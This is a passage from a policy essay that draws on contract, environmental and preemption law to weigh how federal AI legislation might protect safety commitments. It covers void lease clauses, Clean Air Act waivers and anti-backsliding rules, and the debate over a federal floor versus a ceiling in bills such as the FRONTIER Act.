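The void clause clearly misled people, but I think comparing the other two leases is more useful. In the first experiment, 23% of people whose lease contained the void clause paid for the damage themselves, compared with 16% of those whose lease omitted it and 2% of those whose lease stated the law correctly. The last experiment had a similar pattern among people who were told nothing about the law. A statute that makes a clause void may therefore achieve less than one that makes landlords tell tenants their rights, even if every landlord deletes the void clause.

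In the experiment with the $2 prize, participants could search the web, but only 57% of those whose lease had the void clause did so, compared with 91% of those whose lease had no clause. Even among those with the void clause who searched, only 52% got the answer right.

Telling people the law directly worked much better. Participants in the third experiment learned that the landlord had to make repairs and couldn't disclaim liability for negligence in any lease. Among those whose lease had the void clause, the share who thought they would probably win in court rose from 25% to 74%. But they read a short, clear explanation just before answering, and a notice buried in a real lease would probably do less. The stakes were also hypothetical, and people might try harder with $200 of their own money.

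Evidence from real jobs suggests the effect extends beyond surveys. Wilf-Townsend describes research by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara on non-compete clauses, which forbid employees from moving to a competitor. About 40% of workers with such a clause said it was a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, and the figure was roughly the same in states that don't enforce these clauses. Workers' beliefs about the law predicted their decisions, but whether their state enforced the clause didn't seem to. Workers with non-competes also stayed in their jobs longer, though this may partly reflect which workers sign them.

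There is some evidence that businesses treat customers better than their contracts require. *Consumer Contracts in Action* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021) describes a study in which testers returned non-faulty goods to shops whose policies didn't require a refund. Many shops accepted the returns anyway, sometimes after a complaint. Some landlords whose leases contain void clauses may well pay for the television too, but only if the tenant asks.

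### Adding penalties and notice

A landlord who uses a void clause usually loses nothing if a court strikes it out, and gains whenever a tenant obeys it. Suppose a landlord has a hundred tenants, each with a valid $200 claim, and all who pursue it are paid. Based on the figures from the first experiment, the void clause would save the landlord about $1,400 compared with a lease that doesn't mention the subject, and $4,200 compared with one that states the law correctly.

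Wilf-Townsend would penalise businesses that put clearly unenforceable clauses in contracts they use with large numbers of consumers or employees. A business can check the law once and spread the cost over thousands of contracts, while each customer would have to check it separately. The penalty would be limited to clearly unenforceable clauses because it's often hard to predict whether a court will enforce a clause. If businesses risked a fine every time they guessed wrong, they would drop some clauses that are lawful and useful.

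A 2019 amendment to EU law requires member states to have penalties for breaking their national rules on unfair terms. They can limit these penalties to clauses that national law always treats as unfair, and to sellers who keep using a clause after a final ruling against it. The second group would include businesses like those in Cheng's research. When authorities in several countries act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the seller's annual turnover in those countries.

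Massachusetts has a much weaker penalty. A tenant can recover $25, or actual losses if they are higher, from a landlord who knowingly uses certain unlawful clauses. But the state's highest court requires proof of a separate injury, and a tenant who pays without objecting for a repair that was the landlord's responsibility may never realise they were injured.

Furth-Matzkin suggests that landlords could be required to use one of several official leases that state tenants' main rights in plain language. Landlords who ignore the current rules might ignore this one too. In her Boston sample, about half the leases left out notices that the law already required. She accepts this objection and thinks the rule would need strong enforcement. Another option is to have contracts approved in advance. When Israel offered businesses five years of protection for approved contracts, few applied, because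 they didn't think the protection was worth the risk of having their clauses struck out.

Most of this research is about people without lawyers, so it provides little evidence about the large companies that buy access to frontier models. It is more relevant to a developer's own staff. If an engineer's contract forbids reporting safety problems to a regulator, the engineer may well obey that clause even though it is void. A law could require the contract to state the right to report, and fine the developer for including the void clause even if nobody obeyed it.

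The Unfair Contract Terms Directive also lets consumer organisations challenge a standard clause before it has harmed anyone. A regulator could do the same for AI contracts when neither the developer nor its customer has a reason to sue. However, it would need a right to see the contracts, because those with large customers are usually confidential.

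## Environmental law: stricter rules allowed, later weakening barred

Pollution, like a missing AI safeguard, mostly harms people outside any contract, so voiding contract terms does little to prevent it. Environmental law relies mainly on floor preemption, which sets a minimum standard but allows stricter ones, and anti-backsliding rules, which bar later weakening. Most of these rules bind governments.

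### Section 116 and the California exception

Section 116 of the Clean Air Act, the main federal statute on air pollution, is a simple case of floor preemption. According to GovInfo's *Title 42*, a state or city can adopt any limit on air pollution unless it is "less stringent" than certain limits already in force. If a federal standard allows a type of factory to emit 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day, a state can set the limit at 60 kilograms but not at 140.

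The floor also includes limits that the state itself has set. Each state writes a plan for meeting national air quality standards and submits it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Once the EPA approves the plan, the state can't enforce limits weaker than those in the plan unless the EPA approves a revision. Similarly, an AI law could let a developer write its own safety framework but require a regulator's consent to weaken it.

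Rossi and Hutton (2013) explain in *Federal Preemption and Clean Energy Floors* that floor preemption is the norm in American environmental law. Like Buzbee, they favour it because a floor stops states from competing for industry with ever weaker rules, while stricter states can still try new approaches. They acknowledge that some scholars doubt this competition does much harm.

Section 116 makes an exception for vehicles. Carmakers sell the same models nationwide, and in the 1960s they faced the prospect of different emission rules in every state. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting standards for new vehicles, except for California, which had started its own controls ten years earlier. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2026 ruling on California's powers.

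California still needs a waiver from the EPA under section 209 of the Act. The state must first determine that its standards are, "in the aggregate", at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that this determination is arbitrary, that California doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards conflict with the Act's requirements for federal vehicle standards. Those requirements include giving manufacturers enough time to develop the technology.

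Congress added "in the aggregate" in 1977, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). The change lets California accept a weaker limit on one pollutant in exchange for a stricter limit on another, if the whole package protects people at least as well. California had wanted this kind of trade because the engine technology of the time made it hard to cut carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides together.

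In the same year, Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them by May 2025. California's air regulator estimates that the states following its standards account for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles registered in the United States. Because states must copy the standards exactly, carmakers face two sets of standards rather than fifty.

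The arrangement has also helped the federal government. The first federal vehicle standards largely copied California's, and California required on-board systems for detecting emission faults two years before Congress did. Congress could do something similar for AI by letting one state set stricter rules than federal law and letting other states copy those rules word for word. But the stricter state would depend on federal permission, and California's experience since 2025 shows how risky that is.

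### Congress cancels three waivers

The EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and has fully denied only one. In February 2025 it tried a new way to undo waivers. It sent Congress three that the previous administration had granted and described them as "rules".

The label mattered because of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets Congress cancel a new agency rule by a simple majority in each house, whereas most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. The statute doesn't cover decisions about one party's case, and the EPA had always said that waivers were such decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the statute covers, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on procedure, both agreed.

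The House voted to cancel the waivers anyway. Senate leaders then won a procedural vote that let the Senate do the same without formally overruling the parliamentarian. President Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025. They cancelled the waivers for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, its requirement that manufacturers sell more zero-emission trucks, and its limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy engines.

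Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency can't reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. This works like an anti-backsliding rule in reverse, because it makes a cut in protection hard to undo. If the Act applies to waivers, a future EPA might be unable to restore these three.

California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, they argue that the EPA had no power to relabel the waivers and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and principles of federalism. The government answers that "California lost a vote in Congress" and that this isn't against the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business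 lobby, supports the government. It argues in its brief, summarised on its *California v. United States* page, that courts can't hear a claim that Congress broke the Congressional Review Act when it passed a law.

The states may well lose on at least some of these claims. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards* records that the court heard the government's motion to dismiss on February 19, 2026. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* reports that the judge said at the hearing that certain claims faced "a significant challenge" because of an earlier appeals court ruling. In July the appeals court let three groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case, but it didn't rule on the resolutions. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the case was still pending in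 early November.

California has done better against a second attempt. In June and July 2026 the EPA relabelled six more waivers and sent them to Congress. One dated from 2009, and the others covered cars, lawn equipment, harbour craft and ships in port. California challenged the first four, and on September 2 Judge Howell ruled that the state was likely to win. The EPA had written in the waiver documents that they weren't rules, and she accused the agency of "Orwellian doublethink" for arguing both that it had reclassified them and that it hadn't. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026), her order requires the EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications and give them no effect.

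The administration appealed within two weeks (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators backed the appeal in November, arguing that the judge had interfered with Congress's control of its own procedures. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the waivers under the fast-track process.

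The ruling doesn't settle the older case over the first three waivers. In Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke Six of California’s Waivers*, law professor Ann Carlson writes that judges may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision. Congress had not yet acted when Howell ruled, but it has already passed the resolutions in the older case.

A state that sets a stricter factory limit under section 116 doesn't have this problem, because it needs no waiver. There is no federal decision for an agency to relabel, and Congress would probably have to amend the Clean Air Act to block the limit. This is a good reason for a federal AI law to preserve stricter state rules without making states apply for permission.

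#### What the manufacturers did

When the EPA withdrew part of an earlier waiver in 2019, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep reducing emissions. They had already paid to update their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022.

In 2023, several truck manufacturers promised California that they would follow its truck standards even if someone successfully challenged the state's authority to set them. After the 2025 resolutions, four of them, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo's separate truck company, sued over the standards, arguing that the resolutions had ended the state's power to regulate them (case available on Midpage).

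Electric trucks were much harder to sell than electric cars, so the two cases don't simply show that carmakers keep their promises and truck manufacturers don't. They do suggest that a voluntary commitment is a poor substitute for a legal floor when the commitment becomes expensive to keep, which is also when a safeguard is most likely to need legal support.

### Permits that can't get weaker

American environmental law also has several anti-backsliding rules. The most detailed is in the Clean Water Act. The act requires a factory that discharges waste into a river to have a permit with limits on each pollutant. If no national guideline exists for the factory's industry, the official writing the permit sets the limits using professional judgement.

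Suppose the official allows 20 milligrams of a metal per litre of waste water, and the EPA later publishes a guideline of 30 for the whole industry. When the factory renews its permit, section 402(o) keeps the limit at 20 unless an exception applies. The section has a separate rule for limits that officials set to protect the quality of a particular river.

The text on GovInfo lists the exceptions, and most of them would make sense for AI safeguards too:

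| A permit limit can become weaker if | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| The factory has changed substantially, in a way that justifies it | The developer has removed a dangerous capability from the model |
| New information would have justified a weaker limit originally | Research shows that the model never posed the risk |
| The official made a technical mistake or misread the law | The regulator misread a test result |
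| Events outside the factory's control require it, and there is no reasonable remedy | An outside security supplier closes and nobody can replace it |
| The factory has received one of several permit changes listed elsewhere in the Act | The regulator grants an exemption that the law provides for |
| The factory installed and properly ran the required equipment, but still missed the limit | The developer built the required filter, but it blocks fewer dangerous requests than expected |

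When a factory qualifies for an exception, its new permit can be weaker than its old one. But the new permit still can't be weaker than the national guideline in force at the time, and it can't cause the river to violate its water quality standard.

The exception for new information excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods. Copying this exclusion into AI law would be difficult. Tests of dangerous capabilities are still fairly crude, and a better test might show that a safeguard is unnecessary. But if any new test could justify weaker safeguards, developers would look for the most lenient one, much as German agencies looked for the weakest union. A sensible compromise might be to accept a new test only if someone other than the developer chose it.

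Section 402(o) protects the limit in the permit, not the factory's actual level of discharge. A factory with a limit of 20 that has been discharging only 10 can go back to 20 without breaking the rule. If the law locked in the lower figure, the factory would have a reason not to discharge less than its limit. An AI law would also have to choose whether to lock in what a developer is required to do or what it actually does.

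### When the standard itself changes

The Clean Air Act has an anti-backsliding rule for national air quality standards, which limit how much of a pollutant the air may contain. The EPA can relax a standard if the science changes, but under section 172(e), areas that haven't met the old standard must still have controls "not less stringent" than before. The EPA has twelve months to put these requirements in place, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 42*.

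If the ozone standard were relaxed, a city that had failed to meet the old standard might meet the new one without cleaning its air. Section 172(e) of the Clean Air Act stops the city from dropping its pollution controls just because the standard was relaxed.

The section doesn't cover what happens when a new standard is stricter than the old one. This happened in 1997, when the EPA replaced its ozone standard, which measured ozone over one hour, with a stricter one that measured it over eight. When the EPA later put the new standard into effect, some areas could have dropped controls that the old one had required. The EPA accepted that Congress wouldn't have wanted this, but it still let areas drop some of them. In *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the EPA had let them drop too many.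 A later opinion, *Natural Resources Defense Coun v. EPA, et al* (published on Justia), quotes the court's view that Congress wanted air quality "never allowed to retreat" once it had improved.

The same problem arose when the EPA lowered the ozone limit from 84 parts per billion to 75 and revoked the old limit. The agency argued that no area could meet 75 without first meeting 84. But the revocation also removed the deadlines for reaching 84, and in 2018 the court ruled against the EPA, as ELR's *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018) reports. The EPA can replace an old standard only if it keeps adequate protections against backsliding.

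Frontier developers often restructure their safety frameworks when they revise them. A new version might set a stricter overall goal but drop a specific test that the old version required. A rule that only forbade "weaker" frameworks would probably allow this, so the rule would need to cover individual safeguards as well as overall goals.

### The air-conditioner case

The federal law on appliance efficiency has the simplest anti-backsliding rule of the three. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the energy secretary can't issue an amended standard that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient. The law has no list of exceptions like the one in the Clean Water Act.

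The leading case on this clause is Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham (2004). In the last days of the Clinton administration, the Department of Energy finished a new standard for central air conditioners, which appeared in the Federal Register on January 22, 2001. The standard raised the minimum efficiency rating from 10 to 13, which cuts the electricity needed for the same cooling by about 23%. Manufacturers had until 2006 to comply.

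The Bush administration postponed the rule's effective date and in 2002 replaced the standard of 13 with one of 12, which would have cut electricity use by only about 17%. It argued that the standard of 13 had never taken effect, so the existing standard was still 10 and raising it to 12 was an improvement.

Environmental and consumer groups and several states sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that the clause applied from the day the department published the final standard. Otherwise, the department could have avoided the clause by postponing a standard and then lowering it. Manufacturers also needed to know which standard to plan for, and those that had started designing more efficient models would have been at a disadvantage if the standard changed. The standard of 13 took effect in 2006.

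An AI law would need to specify just as clearly when a commitment becomes binding. A developer might announce a safeguard for its next model, receive praise for it, and withdraw it a week before release. If the rule applied only to safeguards already in use, the withdrawal would not violate it.

#### Ways around the clause

Agencies have since looked for other ways around the clause. In 2020 the Department of Energy created a separate class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle in an hour or less, and this class had no efficiency standard at first. The department argued that people wanted faster machines. Critics thought it had simply exempted some dishwashers from the old standard. The department reversed the decision in 2022, but in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the department hadn't properly justified the reversal.

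In May 2025 the department announced 47 deregulatory actions, many of them proposals to weaken or repeal efficiency and water-use standards. The main legal question about the repeals is whether abolishing a standard counts as adopting an "amended standard". The department could argue that it doesn't, but the argument that it does seems stronger, particularly after Abraham. Abolishing a standard lets a product use more energy than any amendment would, and Congress is unlikely to have banned weakening a standard slightly while allowing the department to abolish it. Still, a better-drafted clause would have mentioned repeal.

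The clause does not bind Congress either. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a new standard for gas-fired tankless water heaters, much as it did with California's waivers.

### Do floors become ceilings?

In environmental law, a minimum standard could become a maximum in practice, either because states stop adding to the federal rules or because firms stop doing more than their permits require.

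Adler's 2007 law review article *When Is Two a Crowd?* explains how a federal floor might discourage states from creating their own programmes. People tend to want more environmental protection as they become richer and learn more about pollution, so without federal law, a state would eventually respond with its own programme. With a federal floor in place, a state programme adds less, but the state still has to pay to set it up and run it.

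A state would probably adopt a programme that cost $10 million a year and brought benefits worth $15 million. But if a federal floor already provided $9 million of those benefits, the state would be paying $10 million for the remaining $6 million, so it would not adopt the programme. Its residents would get $9 million of benefits instead of $15 million, although they would not be paying for a state programme.

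Adler notes that federal action can also encourage state regulation by drawing attention to a problem and by making it cheaper for states to regulate, for example because they can build on federal research. He says only that federal regulation may crowd out state regulation, and finds that the history of wetland protection is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. He also points out that more regulation isn't always better, so a state that regulates less because of federal action isn't necessarily making a mistake.

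Some states have limited their own ability to go beyond federal minimums. The Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation in Washington, found in 2013 that 36 states had laws that could restrict their agencies or local governments from protecting waters that the federal Clean Water Act doesn't cover. Some of these laws forbid rules stricter than the federal ones, while others require an agency to give special reasons first. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the range of wetlands that the Act covers, and these laws can make it harder for state agencies to protect the wetlands that lost coverage.

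This is better evidence that floors can become ceilings than Adler's model is, but it doesn't show that the federal floor was the cause. A legislature that dislikes regulation might have passed few environmental rules of its own anyway. And the states that copied California's vehicle standards chose stricter rules when they could have relied on the federal ones. Floor preemption seems to let states sort themselves into those that want more protection and those that don't.

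The evidence on firms is more encouraging. John McClelland and John Horowitz found in 1999 that American pulp and paper mills discharged, on average, about half the water pollution their permits allowed. If the mills had treated the legal limit as a target, their discharges should have been much closer to it.

Part of the explanation is that discharges vary from day to day. A mill that aimed for exactly its limit would exceed it about half the time, so it aims lower. Enforcement seems to matter too. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward reported in 2008 that when a regulator fined one mill, other mills in the same state reduced their pollution, including those already well within their limits.

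In a 2003 study of fourteen pulp mills in four countries, Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton found that pressure from neighbours and environmental groups led mills to do more than the law required, though managers differed in how they responded. But the most expensive improvements mostly came from regulation, because few mills would pay for them unless their competitors did too.

Frontier developers might leave a similar safety margin if a law set a measurable limit, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that a model may answer, and a regulator tested models without warning. Test results vary, so a developer that aimed for exactly the limit would often fail. A duty to publish a safety framework wouldn't have this effect, because a developer can be certain that it has complied.

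## The case for one national standard

Most environmental law lets states set stricter rules than the federal government does. Many technology companies want Congress to set a ceiling for AI instead, a single federal standard that states can't make stricter. Between June and November 2026, the leading House proposal on frontier AI would have set such a ceiling for some kinds of state law.

One argument for a national standard is that a developer usually trains a frontier model once and sells access to it in every state. If each state had its own testing rules, the developer would have to satisfy all of them or stop serving some states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 partly for this reason. Trahan said the act would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", according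 to her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*.

Supporters also want developers to know before a training run starts what the law will require when it ends, because a run can take months and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As Buzbee, who favours floors, describes the argument, one standard lets manufacturers plan without worrying about what "an array of uncoordinated actors" will do next.

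Another objection is that one state can end up making policy for the rest. In 1967, a House committee considering car emissions accepted that carmakers could build every car to the strictest state's standard, but said buyers everywhere would then pay more, "with benefit only to those in one section of the country". Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption By Federal Environmental Regulation*, quote the committee and agree that a strict state can push some of its costs onto others. Congress chose a national standard but let California keep its own under a waiver. A voter in Ohio might reasonably ask why California legislators should decide which AI models Ohio can use.

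In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI opposes a broad ceiling but accepts part of this case. He thinks frontier development is largely a matter of interstate commerce, which the federal government would ideally regulate. He also accepts that rules written too early for a new technology can be hard to undo.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

The state laws on frontier AI safety so far are much alike, with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely following California's SB 53. A developer can handle most of the differences by following the strictest state. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, though it may have to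 send three reports.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that passed mostly mirrored what companies already did, which helps explain why the state laws are similar. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that the next round of laws may be stricter and less alike. If one state required a developer to publish a test that another state required it to keep secret, following the strictest state's law would no longer satisfy both.

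The best-known estimate of what a patchwork costs covers AI laws of every kind and comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue. Wagener expects businesses to adopt AI faster without state laws, which would make the economy more productive and raise tax receipts.

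The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, which must be fairly strong. Spread over ten years, $561 billion is about $56 billion a year. Federal taxes bring in roughly 17% of national output, so output would have to be about $330 billion a year higher on average, or around 1% of the current US economy. State AI laws might reduce output by that much, but Bullock argues that the laws in force at the end of 2025 placed no significant burden on developers or on the businesses using their systems.

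CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. The first number is quoted more often, but people only have to comply with the bills that passed. Most of the 131 have little to do with catastrophic risk. A ceiling that covered only frontier safety would leave those laws in force, so it would produce only a small part of the $600 billion even if CCIA's assumptions were right. An estimate of tax revenue also can't show whether a law is worth having, because it leaves out the harm the law prevents.

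### When is a ceiling justified?

Glicksman and Levy ask why the federal government needs to regulate something, and then whether the same reason justifies stopping a state from regulating it more strictly. In their environmental examples, they find that the usual reasons for federal law mostly support a minimum standard that states can exceed.

| Reason for federal law | What states tend to do without it | Does it justify a ceiling? |
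|---|---|---|
| Pollution crosses state borders | Regulate too little | No |
| States compete for industry | Regulate too little | No |
| Pooled money and expertise go further | Regulate too little | Only if separate state action would weaken the federal government in negotiations |
| National manufacturers need the same rules everywhere | Set different rules | Yes, if the need is strong |
| Everyone wants a necessary but unpleasant facility to go somewhere else | Regulate too much | Yes |

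If a factory's smoke blows into the next state, its home state has a reason to be lenient, because it gets the jobs while much of the harm falls on its neighbour. A federal minimum fixes this. If the home state unexpectedly chooses a stricter limit, there is no reason to stop it, because that is what Congress wanted. With radioactive waste, the problem is state rules that are too strict. By the late 1970s only three states had sites for low-level waste, and the others had a strong reason to write safety rules that no site could meet. A federal law meant to share the burden among the states would fail if it allowed such rules.

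Glicksman and Levy think Congress should set a ceiling only when it can point to one of the last three reasons in the table, and should name that reason in the statute. A general wish to reduce the burden on business isn't enough, because every environmental law already balances protection against cost. They also think courts should usually refuse to infer a ceiling that Congress didn't write.

Frontier AI looks more like the smoke than the waste. A model trained in California can help someone make a weapon anywhere, and a state that hosts a developer gets much of the tax revenue but only part of the risk. That supports a federal floor. The waste argument might apply to data centres, which many towns don't want, but it has little to do with model safeguards.

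The need for uniform rules is the best argument for a ceiling, and its strength depends on what the state requires. A developer facing two disclosure laws can usually publish one longer document. But a state law about how to train a model, or which questions it must refuse, would be more of a burden, because developers would find it expensive to maintain a separate version for each state. Carmakers have the same problem when incompatible emission standards require two different engines.

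Even then, the 1967 committee's complaint is weaker for AI. The committee thought people outside California would pay for clean air that only Californians needed. If California made developers add a safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons, people in Ohio would share the cost but also get the protection.

Glicksman and Levy also point out that a state has some reason for restraint when its own producers and consumers pay for its rules. California, where most frontier developers' staff live, would lose a lot by driving those developers away, while Illinois would lose less.

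The argument about negotiations could become important if the United States bargains with other countries over limits on AI development. A state that independently restricted AI training might give away something federal negotiators wanted to trade. A state law on publishing safety frameworks seems unlikely to do that.

### One institution and its mistakes

Buzbee worries mainly that ceilings put every decision in one institution at one time. Legislatures and agencies are slow and work with old information, and the firms they regulate lobby them and often know more than they do. If the federal standard turns out to be wrong, a floor lets a state legislature or a court respond, while a ceiling makes everyone wait for the federal government to correct itself. Lawsuits are especially useful because they can force a company to hand over documents that a regulator never saw.

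The FRONTIER Act shows how this might happen. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it lets a Commerce Department official raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If better training methods made models dangerous at a tenth of that threshold, only Congress could extend the Act to them. A state could respond much faster, if the Act let it.

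Rules can still change under a ceiling, though. The same official would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. States also make mistakes. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination that critics called burdensome and hard to comply with, then replaced it with a milder one. Supporters of a ceiling can cite this as a reason not to let states experiment, but supporters of a floor can answer that the mistake affected one state, which then fixed it.

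Bullock objects to the scope of preemption, which he thinks should roughly match the scope of the federal policy that replaces the state laws. If Congress creates protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and requires developers to publish safety information, it could reasonably displace state laws on those two subjects. But it shouldn't use the same bill to displace state laws on self-driving cars.

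He argues mainly from history. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services", but left in place state laws on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. By then the country had decades of experience with air travel. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress waited until 1935 to regulate wholesale sales between states, and it left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers.

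Bullock argues that the faster AI changes, the sooner any ban on state laws should expire, and he suggests two years for narrowly defined categories. Someone could instead argue that Congress shouldn't wait decades, because AI is changing faster than electricity did.

Bullock and Buzbee don't quite agree on whether states should be able to set stricter rules than Congress on the same subjects. Limiting preemption to the subjects that federal rules cover doesn't settle that question. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Bullock says he would accept Congress replacing state laws on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks with strong federal versions. Buzbee's argument counts against doing so, because even a good federal rule can go out of date.

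Bullock accepts it on the grounds that states lack the capacity to do the job well. Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors, but it gave no agency clear power to write detailed rules for them. The developers choose and pay the auditors, so auditors may compete to cause the least trouble. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke their licences. California has a similar problem with safety frameworks. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very general one, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

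This is a strong argument for federal law, but a federal floor would create the same licensing system and expertise as a ceiling, so the case for a ceiling is mostly political. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and Trahan accepted it in exchange for federal rules that Obernolte's party might otherwise have opposed. A ceiling may be worth accepting if it is the only way to get federal safety rules, but not if Congress would pass the same rules with a floor.

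### From a moratorium to a floor

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws did not include a federal standard. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. Senators shortened this to five years, added exceptions and tied it to federal broadband money. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congressional Republicans tried again that November to pass preemption through the annual defence bill but failed.

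President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some broadband funds. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so its effect depends on judges and on how much states want the money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

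Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It combined new federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people used and sold AI systems. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".

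Bullock thought the draft had the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but that its ban on state laws regulating AI development made it worse than nothing. Courts tend to judge a law by its effect, not its label. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state law on chatbots for children might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the model. Bullock worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models would be more capable.

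The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, was much narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors aimed the clause at statutes like SB 53. The consumer group Public Knowledge had objected to the earlier draft's preemption but supported this bill. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

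The new ban covered fewer laws than the June draft, but it had no expiry date, which by Buzbee's argument could make it worse.

The wording also left gaps. "New" might mean later than the Act or additional to it, and if it meant later, SB 53 would survive, which the sponsors didn't intend. States couldn't require reports when someone stole the weights of a smaller model, even though the federal reporting duty covered only frontier models. And since all three areas concern information, a state could arguably still have ordered developers to install a particular safeguard, though it would be odd to let a state require a safeguard it couldn't ask about. Developers would have replied that the Act preserves state rules on the use of AI only if those rules put no obligations on developers about training or release.

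On November 19 Trahan published a new summary that changed section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would let state laws survive if they protect people more than the Act does. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text wasn't out yet, so it's unclear what would make a state law more protective under the bill.

Two rival proposals take the same approach to state law. "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in Transformer, reports that neither Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would override stronger state laws. Neither proposal had become law by early December, nor had the FRONTIER Act, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless its sponsors introduce it again.

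Supporters of one national standard have therefore lost ground, but their argument still has force because a floor lets each state add its own requirements, which is what developers complained about. If developers can't get a ceiling, they may ask for other benefits, such as liability protection for certified firms.

### What a ceiling does to private promises

A federal ceiling limits what states can require. It's less clear whether it limits what a developer can promise, or stops a customer from enforcing that promise in state court. Contract law is mostly state law, so a company that breaks a promise has an incentive to argue that federal law displaces the claim. The Supreme Court has considered this argument several times and mostly rejected it.

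Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992) arose from a lawsuit by a woman with lung cancer and her husband against three cigarette companies. A 1969 federal law required a health warning on each packet and barred states from imposing any other "requirement or prohibition" about smoking and health on cigarette advertising. The Court held that this law blocked the claim that later advertisements should have carried clearer warnings, but not a claim that a company had broken an express warranty, which is a specific promise about its product. Justice Stevens's lead opinion reasoned that the company imposes the requirements of a warranty on itself, while the state only enforces them.

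American Airlines v. Wolens (1995) applied similar reasoning to the Airline Deregulation Act. In 1988 the airline limited the seats and dates available to members of its frequent-flyer programme, even when they used miles they had already earned. Members sued in Illinois for breach of contract and under the state's consumer fraud law. The Court blocked the fraud claim because Illinois was applying its own idea of fairness to how airlines sold their services. It allowed the contract claim because the airline had chosen the terms itself. Congress had wanted airlines to compete by offering better deals, which wouldn't work well if they could break the deals they made.

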